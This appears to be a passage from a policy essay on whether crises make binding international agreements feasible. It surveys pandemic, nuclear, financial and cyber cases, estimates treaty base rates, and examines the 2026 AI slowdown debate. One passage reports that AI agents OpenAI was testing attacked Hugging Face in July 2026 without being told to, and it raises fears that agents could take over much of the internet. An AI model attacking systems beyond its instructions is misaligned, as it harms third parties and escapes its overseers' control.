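| Rapid vaccine development | About $18 billion committed by Operation Warp Speed | Vaccines in use, but US support for the technology cut |
| COVAX | Nearly 2 billion doses delivered | Closed |
| Amended Health Regulations | Adopted June 2024 | In force, but not for the United States |
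| Pandemic Agreement | Adopted May 2025 | Not yet open for signature |

Scientific knowledge was the pandemic's most lasting gain. Companies can still make messenger RNA vaccines, and other countries can learn the method regardless of US policy. But in August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop such vaccines.

Money for prevention was harder to raise than money for the emergency. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over about a decade on pandemic preparedness, but Congress never funded the plan. The WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that the world needed another $10.5 billion a year in international finance for preparedness. The Pandemic Fund, which governments created that year to help fill the gap, raised only about $2 billion in its early years. The WHO's finances have also shrunk. The United States,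 which used to provide about a fifth of its funding, has left the organization, according to Outlook India's *US Completes Withdrawal From World Health Organization* (2026). WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) reports that in May 2025 members approved a base budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, down from a proposed $5.3 billion, but also raised their membership fees by 20%.

### Better pandemic defence as an alternative to risky AI

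People who say that dangerous AI is necessary because the world can't protect itself from pandemics may be thinking of the Pandemic Agreement, and their pessimism about that agreement has some support. Even after millions of deaths, governments have not settled how to share pathogens and vaccines, and one of the largest funders has withdrawn. For a treaty that makes rich countries share scarce goods, p₁, the chance of success once constraints have shifted, may not be much higher than p₀.

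But much of pandemic defence doesn't need a treaty. A single government can pay for vaccine research, keep factories ready, stockpile good masks and improve the air in public buildings. In 2020 the United States did a large part of this in under a year, at a small cost for a rich country. An official who calls such measures infeasible means that voters and legislators lose interest between pandemics. The fate of the $65 billion plan shows that this is a serious obstacle, but it is a soft constraint that the United States has already overcome once.

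An engineered virus could spread faster and kill more people than COVID-19, and 326 days would then be far too long to wait for a vaccine. But the timetable of 2020 offers limited support for the claim that only AGI could shorten the wait enough. Designing the Moderna vaccine took two days, while testing, manufacturing and approval took nearly all the rest of the year. Poor countries waited longer because of decisions about who should get the doses. A better scientist, human or artificial, could probably speed up testing and manufacturing, but so could factories and trial networks set up in advance. In 2021 the G7 endorsed a plan to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, and the plan does not depend on AGI.

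The defender can also fairly point out that the pandemic seems to have tightened some constraints instead of loosening them. The United States belonged to the WHO in 2019 but has since left, and some American health authorities have fewer powers than they had before the pandemic.

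## How often do crises lead to binding agreements, and how soon?

People who argue that a crisis can make cooperation feasible usually cite the ozone hole, the Cuban missile crisis and the 1986 nuclear accident at Chernobyl. They choose these cases largely because each led to a treaty. Crises that led to nothing are left out, so an estimate of how often crises lead to treaties will be too high if it is based on the famous cases.

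The gas leak at Bhopal, India, one of the forgotten cases, killed thousands of people at and around an American-owned pesticide plant in December 1984. After Chernobyl, the UN Environment Programme proposed conventions on chemical accidents modelled on the new nuclear ones, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*. The convention that followed in 1992 was regional, and governments negotiated it through the UN Economic Commission for Europe.

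One way to reduce the bias is to start from crises instead of treaties and compare crises of the same kind. Nuclear power has had three very prominent accidents since 1979, all within the remit of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body.

### Three nuclear accidents

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 released little radiation and led to no treaty, though governments considered one. *Overview of the International Legal Framework Governing the Safe and Peaceful Uses* (Rautenbach, Tonhauser and Wetherall, 2019) traces the idea to the mid-1960s, when IAEA members worked on a draft agreement on emergency assistance but judged it unattainable. After Three Mile Island, the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands asked the IAEA to bring governments together to prepare a convention. Experts met in 1982 and agreed that a binding text would be useful but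 slow to negotiate, so advisory rules should come first. The IAEA published two sets of guidelines, in 1984 and 1985.

Chernobyl's reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing for nearly three days, and the first public sign of the accident came from Sweden, where workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to call a meeting of experts. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 countries met from 21 July to 15 August. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted one convention on notifying other countries of an accident and another on providing assistance. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states and took effect a month later.

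The guidelines that followed Three Mile Island made this speed possible. Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that Soviet officials had helped draft the earlier guidelines on reporting accidents, which became the basis for the new convention. An observer in 1985 would have concluded that Three Mile Island had changed nothing internationally, even though the guidelines already contained much of the next treaty.

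The conventions required little. A government must report an accident only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect safety in another country. Accidents with nuclear weapons are exempt, although the five states that then admitted to having them promised to report such accidents voluntarily. The Netherlands wanted countries to report every accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant, and the conference referred the proposal to the IAEA's board for later discussion. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, called the notification agreement "the common denominator that was achievable today." West European governments estimated their losses, mainly contaminated food, at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the Soviet Union refused to discuss compensation.

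Agreements on harder subjects took longer. Governments approved a Convention on Nuclear Safety only in June 1994, eight years after the accident, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. The IAEA dates the main reforms of the compensation rules to 1988 and 1997.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan, and more than 160,000 people fled their homes. The IAEA drew up an action plan, and Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) followed the drafts. An early proposal was for the agency to inspect 10% of the world's roughly 440 reactors over three years, perhaps choosing them at random, but the agency dropped it. The next draft committed countries to invite regular reviews, and the one after that only "strongly encouraged" them to do so voluntarily. Diplomats named the United States, India, Pakistan and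 China among the countries that insisted safety was a national matter. Less than six months after the accident, one Western diplomat said that people were less willing to act "as thoughts of Fukushima fade slightly."

The board approved the plan in September 2011 without making anything in it compulsory. Canada called the draft a "timid response", according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011). Switzerland tried again in December 2013, proposing an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required operators to improve existing plants as well as new ones. Two-thirds of the countries voting agreed to hold a conference on it, but the conference worked by consensus, and in February 2015 it adopted a non-binding declaration instead (full text in IAEA's *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland*, 2015). According to The Japan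 Times (2015), opponents argued that an amendment would get stuck in national parliaments. Swissinfo noted that American and Russian envoys had worked together against the proposal when the war in Ukraine had brought relations between their countries to a post-Cold War low.

The contrast between Chernobyl and Fukushima looks smaller when they are compared on the same remedy. In 1986 Blix said the IAEA would consider mandatory minimum safety standards, but neither accident led to compulsory standards with outside inspection. Chernobyl led to a duty to warn neighbouring countries, which placed almost no burden on governments. That duty already existed by 2011, so after Fukushima only the burdensome measures were left. France, which has one of the largest nuclear industries, wanted stricter international action, but the United States, China and others resisted it.

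### Bank rules and a computer worm

The financial crisis of 2008 threatened banks across the rich world at once. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had warned in 2003 that easy credit was building up hidden risks. After the American bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, published proposals in December 2009 and finished new standards, known as Basel III, a year later. The standards required banks to raise more of their funding from shareholders, who would bear losses first.

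Basel III is not a treaty, and the Basel Committee cannot compel anyone to follow it. Its standards bind banks only once national lawmakers or regulators adopt them, as the European Union and the United States did in 2013. Wilkinson and colleagues, in the Chatham House review, treat it as the clearest success among their cases, and most major financial centres do follow it. They also note that poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them. The committee was created in response to an earlier crisis, the failure of a German bank in 1974, so it already existed when the 2008 crisis began.

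The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 led to no binding rule, though it cost about $8 billion worldwide by one estimate. A researcher stopped its spread by registering a web address, and Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw two months earlier, so there was little pressure for a legal remedy. Investigators later attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea. UN members had already agreed on voluntary norms for state behaviour online in 2015, and Wilkinson and colleagues think the attack helped clarify what states regard as off-limits, such as hospitals. The UN adopted a convention on cybercrime in December 2024, but it grew out of a 2019 Russian initiative and deals mainly with criminals, not with attacks by governments.

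### Agreements without a disaster

Governments sometimes sign treaties before anything has gone badly wrong. In December 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets each of them inspect the others' stations at any time. The Soviet government accepted these inspections while refusing them at home, presumably because it had little to hide in Antarctica. Scientists from the same countries had just spent eighteen months cooperating there during the International Geophysical Year.

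The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon, was partly linked to a crisis. For years the Soviet Union had refused to discuss such a ban unless the United States also gave up its foreign bases, and it dropped this condition as relations improved after the Cuban missile crisis.

Both treaties banned things that nobody was yet doing on any scale, so few people stood to lose from them. The Option Space mentions them as counterexamples to the idea that agreement needs a disaster, but doubts that AI will follow the same pattern, given commercial competition and the growing role of national security.

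Governments also reached two later agreements without a sudden crisis to prompt them. The Mine Ban Treaty was signed in 1997, 14 months after Canada's 1996 invitation, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2016, governments agreed at Kigali to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. Wilkinson and colleagues use the Kigali agreement to show the value of drafting a text years in advance, but the agreement also weakens their claim that durable international rules rarely come from foresight alone.

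### The record side by side

The table below lists ten crises, including those from earlier sections, and two treaties that governments concluded without a crisis. "Lag" is the time from the crisis to the first binding agreement made in response. "First draft" is the earliest formal proposal for the remedy. The dates for early warnings are matters of judgment, since some expert had usually worried about the danger even earlier.

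| Crisis | Early expert warning | First draft | First binding agreement | Lag | Not achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, Aug 1945 | 1944 | 1946 | None on international control | – | Control of all nuclear materials |
| Cuba, Oct 1962 | 1958 | Apr 1962 | June 1963 (hotline) | 8 months | Complete test ban |
| Three Mile Island, Mar 1979 | 1957 | Mid-1960s | None | – | Duty to report accidents, until 1986 |
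| Ozone hole, May 1985 | 1974 | 1983 | Sept 1987 | 28 months | Full phase-out, until 1990 |
| Chernobyl, Apr 1986 | 1957 | Mid-1960s | Sept 1986 | 5 months | Compensation; mandatory safety standards |
| SARS, Mar 2003 | 1995 | 1998 | May 2005 | 26 months | Adequate detection in many countries |
| Financial crisis, Sept 2008 | 2003 | Dec 2009 | None; Basel III standards in Dec 2010 | – | International enforcement |
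| Fukushima, Mar 2011 | 2002 | June 2011 | None | – | Compulsory inspections |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Mar 2017 | 2015 (voluntary norms) | None | – | Binding limits on state cyberattacks |
| COVID-19, Jan 2020 | 2007 | Jan 2022 | June 2024 (health regulations) | 52 months | Sharing of pathogens and vaccines |
| *No crisis: Antarctica* | – | 1948 | Dec 1959 | – | Settlement of territorial claims |
| *No crisis: outer space* | – | 1960 | Jan 1967 | – | Ban on other weapons in orbit |

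Five of the ten crises led to a binding international agreement within five years, and two did so within one year. Even if these ten were a random sample, five out of ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. They are not a random sample, because even the failures on the list are famous, so the rate for all crises of similar severity is probably below half.

Having a draft before the crisis seems to have helped. Governments reached a binding agreement in four of the six crises where a draft already existed. After COVID-19, when there was no draft, they took nearly twice as long to reach an agreement as in the slowest of those four. But there are very few cases, and Three Mile Island shows that a draft can go unused in one crisis and succeed in the next.

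The agreements also differ greatly in what they required. The hotline, the Chernobyl conventions and the health regulations mostly obliged governments to communicate with each other. Only the ozone treaty made powerful countries give up something of substantial economic value, and producers of the restricted chemicals expected to profit from the replacements. Rivals therefore accepted a restriction that required substantial sacrifice within a few years of a crisis in one case in ten, or two if the partial test ban of August 1963 qualifies.

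Studies that start from disasters are less encouraging than the famous cases. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries over eight years and found that those with more frequent or more severe natural disasters did not improve their disaster policies more than others. National policy is presumably easier to change than a treaty, so crises may lead to treaties even less often, but the study covers only a short period and events that most governments already expect. Datasets of treaties alone cannot show how often crises lead to agreements, because they omit the crises that produced none.

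A signed treaty may also fail to solve the problem. Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies for a 2022 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and concluded that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, with exceptions in trade and finance. Enforcement provisions were the only design choice that seemed able to make treaties in other areas more effective.

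### Could anyone have recognised the conditions beforehand?

The Option Space compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 and proposed five conditions under which a warning shot (an event that makes a larger future danger credible) tends to produce an international agreement:

- an existing institution with the expertise and standing to convene governments;
- clear evidence of what caused the harm;
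- harm that crosses borders;
- political incentives that favour cooperation;
- a solution that is ready to use.

The newsletter appropriately presents these as a rough map, not a predictive model. It chose cases that were well documented, often cited in debates about AI, and different in their results. That is a sensible way to find hypotheses, but it is easy to find five conditions that fit four cases, and choosing frequently cited cases introduces a bias that a count of crises should avoid.

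Some of the conditions are also harder than others to judge before an agreement is reached. In 1985 anyone could have checked whether the IAEA existed, and the cause and spread of Chernobyl's fallout were clear within weeks. It is harder to tell whether a solution is ready. The newsletter says one was ready for the ozone treaty, although most commercial substitutes for CFCs came after it. Political alignment is the least useful condition for forecasting, because people usually see that governments signed an agreement and infer that their incentives favoured it.

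Fukushima is a good test of the conditions listed in The Option Space because the paper mentions the accident only in passing. Three conditions favoured a binding agreement: the IAEA had more experience and staff than in 1986, the cause was clear, and officials had concrete proposals within three months. But the harm fell overwhelmingly on Japan, and several powerful countries, including the United States and China, resisted the proposals. The list fits the lack of a binding agreement only if these last two conditions matter more than the first three, and it gives no weights.

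Wilkinson and colleagues are more pessimistic about the present. They argue that binding coordination on frontier AI is close to impossible for now, because the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI companies by treaty and China cannot accept outsiders inspecting its models and how developers train them. They think a crisis could change this by shortening the time for decisions, weakening those who can block them and making inaction look worse. They want governments to prepare by drafting modular treaties, agreeing on "red lines" and giving the public institutes that test AI systems a formal role in emergencies. Their estimate of p₀ (the chance of agreement if today's constraints persist) is very low, but they think preparation can raise p₁ (the chance once those constraints shift).

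Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three main cases, the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, to differ in global impact and type of response. They conclude that lasting rules are most likely when a crisis harms all the major powers equally, its cause is clear, technical experts have authority and suitable institutions already exist. The equal-harm condition does not fit Chernobyl or COVID-19 well. Chernobyl hurt the Soviet Union and Europe far more than the United States or China, yet all of them signed the resulting agreements within months. COVID-19 struck every major power within weeks, and they cooperated poorly. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the poor cooperation to disputes over the virus's origin and distrust of experts. This is plausible, but someone judging the prospects in February 2020 would have had to foresee both the disputes and the distrust.

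These objections weaken their theory more than their practical advice. Governments can draft a treaty or fund inspection technology without knowing which crisis will come, and the Kigali agreement suggests that such work can be useful even without a crisis.

### How good are forecasts of political change?

If the conditions are hard to recognise in advance, expert judgment may not help much. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting some 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He typically asked whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease. On average the experts did little better than someone who gave each outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends. Events they called impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of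 the time.

Tetlock's results partly weaken and partly support the necessity claim. Experts who say that an AI treaty has no chance are making a kind of prediction that has often been wrong. But the 15% figure does not transfer directly to treaties, since many of Tetlock's questions concerned ordinary changes, such as a rise in a country's debt, which happen far more often than major arms agreements. And if simple projections beat most experts, then "there will be no treaty next year" will usually be a good forecast. It becomes a poor forecast when it is extended over decades or treated as certain.

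Longer-range forecasts can sometimes be useful. In a 2023 article, Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5 to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes in national borders. Nuclear programmes are slow and need reactors and engineers, so they leave more clues than sudden political breaks do.

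In *The feasibility of climate action* (2023), the energy policy researchers Jessica Jewell and Aleh Cherp propose a way to judge feasibility without relying on intuition. Their "feasibility spaces" combine an inside view, based on the barriers to a particular plan and how people might overcome them, with an outside view, based on how often similar plans have succeeded. The analyst collects comparable past cases, measures their outcomes and the features likely to matter, and plots them together with the proposal. If the proposal lies among past successes, it is probably feasible. If it lies far from all of them, its supporters need to explain what would make it different.

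An earlier study by Vadim Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021) used historical precedents in this way. They looked for rapid declines in fossil-fuel electricity in 105 countries between 1960 and 2018 and compared them with the declines needed to limit global warming to 1.5°C. The fastest declines mostly happened in small countries such as Denmark, and the declines in coal use that many scenarios require in Asia had few precedents.

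A similar map for treaties could start with two features: how much the strongest countries must give up, and how much access inspectors need to their territory. The hotline and the Chernobyl conventions require little of either. The ozone treaty required countries to give up more but needed few inspections. The Baruch Plan and the complete test ban sought in 1963 would have needed intrusive inspections, and both failed. A treaty to limit the computing power used to train AI would probably require a lot of both, although remote verification could reduce the access inspectors need.

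Some binding agreements have included intrusive inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows international inspectors into commercial chemical plants, and a 1987 missile treaty let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's countries. But governments negotiated over chemical weapons for more than a decade, and Iraq's use of poison gas in the 1980s strengthened the case for an agreement without leading to a quick one. We can't use past agreements to judge shifts that have no precedent, and the ozone treaty itself would have looked like an outlier in 1985.

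### What rate does the record support?

The chance that a crisis leads to an agreement is only part of what a feasibility estimate needs, because nobody knows when the next suitable crisis will come. A more useful figure is the opening rate, the yearly chance that a blocked alternative becomes politically feasible. A rough estimate comes from how long governments took to adopt specific proposals. It has to include the proposals that are still waiting:

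| Proposal | First proposed | Binding and in force | Years of waiting to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on atmospheric nuclear tests | 1959 | 1963 | 4 |
| Wider duty to report disease outbreaks | 1995 | Adopted 2005 | 10 |
| Limits on CFCs | 1974 | Agreed 1987 | 13 |
| Duty to report nuclear accidents and give help | About 1966 | 1986 | 20 |
| Compulsory international nuclear safety inspections | 1986 | No | 40 |
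| Complete nuclear test ban | 1955 | No | 71 |
| International control of nuclear materials | 1946 | No | 80 |

If the chance of adoption is the same every year, the best estimate of it is the number of adoptions divided by the total years of waiting. The four successes took 47 years in total, which gives 4/47, or about 8.5% a year. Including the three failures raises the total to 238 years and lowers the estimate to 4/238, or about 1.7% a year. Leaving out the failures makes the rate look five times as high. Over ten years, the chance of adoption would be 59% at the higher rate and about 16% at the lower.

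With only four successes, standard methods give a wide range of roughly 0.5% to 4% a year. That range assumes the seven proposals are a fair sample, which they are not, because they are only the cases covered in this account. Adding the chemical weapons and missile treaties would raise the rate, and adding the many proposals that diplomats have forgotten would lower it. Counting the complete test ban as a success when governments signed it in 1996 would raise the rate to about 2.4%.

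The rate is also not constant, because adoptions cluster after crises. An average of 1.7% could mean almost no chance in many years and a good chance in a few. The rate should be above average for a proposal with a finished text and a powerful sponsor, and below average for one that requires rivals to open secret facilities. The record therefore supports an opening rate of at most a few per cent a year for a demanding agreement between rivals, and there is no good evidence for a more precise figure.

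## Did the AI incidents of 2026 make restraint more feasible?

Most of the historical cases are limited as evidence because we know what governments did after the crisis, but only sometimes what informed people had thought possible before it. For AI in 2026, we have those earlier judgments in writing. Between January and March, the head of a leading AI company and a group of policy researchers each published a view of how far anyone could restrain AI. A serious incident followed in July, giving companies and governments nearly five months to respond by early December.

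### What informed people thought possible early in the year

In January Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI, a combination of data and computing power, is so simple that if one company held back, others would finish nearly as soon. If all the companies in democratic countries held back, by agreement or by law, he expected authoritarian states to carry on. He did not see how anyone could persuade those states to stop, because AI is worth so much to them and a deal would be so hard to enforce.

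This race-based form of the necessity claim combines an estimate about rival companies, which a single government could regulate, with one about rival states, which no government can. Amodei was less pessimistic about the companies. He saw a path to a "slight moderation" of the pace, in which democracies would deny autocracies advanced chips for a few years and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully, while laws and industry standards managed the race between companies. But he added that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation, because AI could make trillions of dollars a year.

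Anthropic's policy moved the same way. In February it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic may be realistic about its rivals, but making its restraint conditional also gives them a reason to expect a race.

In March the Chatham House researchers judged binding international coordination on frontier AI close to impossible for the time being.

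### From "untenable" to "we must slow the pace"

Amodei's position had begun to shift before the July incident. In June he explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why Anthropic and other safety advocates had asked for so little. They had concentrated on transparency laws, chip controls and data collection, which were not enough but "have felt like all that was possible." Kingdon's Washington specialists also tended to ask only for what seemed possible. The modest requests of 2024 and 2025 therefore reflect what advocates expected as much as what legislators would have refused.

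By June, Amodei wanted binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for dangers in four areas, including biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block a model that failed. He attributed the change largely to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattacks had alarmed governments and banks.

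In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and since the summer this had made progress much faster. He also pointed to the Hugging Face attack. It had hurt nobody and cost little, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

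- each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have;
- companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way;
- the democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify it.

The essay revises Amodei's view of what slowing down would achieve more than his view of whether it could happen. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. Now he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His change of mind also affected feasibility, because Anthropic's willingness to slow down is a soft constraint for every other company, and that constraint had just loosened.

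Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google's AI division and xAI had agreed with Amodei, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of the leading companies had signed an open letter about being able to pace frontier AI development by the day after its release. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

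Kuran's thresholds offer one explanation for the speed. Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither would slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. People in that position may want restraint for a long time before they say so, and then say so together. The evidence can't show how many of them already wanted restraint in January and how many changed their minds over the summer.

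The agreement was also weaker than the headlines suggested. Neither Altman nor xAI's Elon Musk endorsed the whole plan (Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). Musk first replied "Dario is right", but he later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Holding capabilities back from the public would do nothing about recursive self-improvement, which takes place inside the companies.

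It is hard to say how much of this was due to the Hugging Face attack. Martin thinks the attack frightened the industry's best minds as earlier incidents had not, but he also cites an Anthropic report on users who had sought help that could aid in building biological weapons, and the growing number of scientists giving warnings. That month an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei's June essay shows that opinion was already changing.

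### What the American and Chinese governments agreed

Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the call to slow down. Alberto reports in the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while Beijing called it a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Alberto concluded that the slowdown would not happen.

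Less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to begin a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China said "in November" and called the subject AI, while the Americans called it "super intelligence" or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI in general. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements, which otherwise nearly match.

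The agreement came about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but the attack probably did not start the process. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports that the two governments had resumed official talks on AI in May, before the attack, for the first time since 2024. The attack may have made an incident channel look more useful.

By November the results were modest. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries had established the dialogue and were still setting up the warning channel. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in China that month and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent disclosed the agreement in a television interview, and no written statement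 from the talks includes it (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither Sputnik nor VOA reports a formal round of the new dialogue, so it is unclear whether the two sides held the promised exchange.

By mid-November, the AI channel had not reached the stage of its obvious precedent, the 1963 hotline, which had a signed agreement and a working machine at each end.

### The White House accord

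On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The one-page text asks each company for four layers of oversight: internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no enforceable requirements.

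An executive order issued the same day does bind federal agencies. According to IANS, it directs them to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies over regulating them. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding.

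The accord gained deadlines after administration officials met the signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for checking that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The concern about models entering other systems clearly reflects incidents like the one in July. However, the companies hire their own auditors, and the White House named no penalty for missing a deadline.

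### What the companies did on their own

In August, Axios reported, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training models intended for release. In September, according to the Associated Press, it paused training of its latest models until it was confident that it had better safeguards. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay the company's initial public offering.

Anthropic began to work with embedded evaluators, as Amodei had promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz judges that this promise and OpenAI's matching one have not been fully kept. The companies let evaluators in but do not show them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

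On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law and described what Anthropic was already doing. It had postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that small-scale research continues, and that Anthropic will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. After it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will wait 14 days before using that model to make the next generation more capable.

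Amodei wants the law to go much further. He proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Regulators could also stop a company from training or using a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he named no capability thresholds and presented Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He also said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

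Suppose a company moves to a new generation of models every six months. A 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most about 8%, and a 60- to 90-day wait by at most a third to a half. The real effect would be smaller, since staff could prepare other parts of the next model during the wait.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November essay, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). By contrast, AI shares had fallen in September after the first calls for a slowdown, and Martin expected market pressure to pull companies away from restraint. One day's price is weak evidence that investors accept restraint, especially since the essay also described how quickly Claude was replacing software that Anthropic used to buy from others.

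### Proposals in Congress

Some legislators want much more than Amodei does. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Another Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and said it could not wait until 2027. Kingdon would count drafting a bill as useful preparation because it puts a proposal into legal language, but by the start of December Congress had not enacted any of these proposals.

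State legislatures had gone further, but before the July attack, so their laws were not responses to it. Anthropic helped to pass laws in California and New York in 2025 and in Illinois in early 2026 that make AI companies more open about their safety practices.

The table sorts the year's main changes by how firmly they commit anyone:

| Date | Change | Kind | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
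| Early 2026 | Illinois transparency law | Binding rule | Passed before the July attack |
| June | Amodei asks for government power to block unsafe models | Statement | No federal law |
| September | Employees' open letter | Statement | Endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| September | Rival chief executives back a slower pace | Statement | No joint limit on progress |
| August–September | OpenAI pauses parts of its training | Voluntary act | OpenAI decides when to resume |
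| September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit evaluators | Voluntary act | Under way, with less access than promised |
| September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Voluntary act | Channel still being set up in November |
| September | White House accord | Voluntary act | First deadlines on 31 December |
| September | Executive order on "super intelligence" | Binding rule | Changes terms used by federal agencies |
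| November | Trump and Xi on human control of military AI | Statement | Not in writing |
| November | Anthropic delays training and adopts a 14-day wait | Voluntary act | Anthropic can end it at any time |
| November | Proposals in Congress to ban or pause advanced AI | Statement | Not law |

### How much movement is that?

On an optimistic reading, restraint became more feasible very quickly. In January a leading developer thought a substantial slowdown untenable. Eight months later he was asking for one, his main competitors had publicly agreed, and the American and Chinese leaders had put AI risk on a summit agenda. Companies had also begun to ask for rules that would bind them. DuPont accepted limits on CFCs in 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol, so a change in industry's position can be an early sign of a binding agreement.

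The comparison has limits because DuPont expected to sell a replacement. Still, Anthropic, as one of the leaders, might lose less from a general slowdown than companies trying to catch up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to regulate it, and asks why anyone should let the industry police itself.

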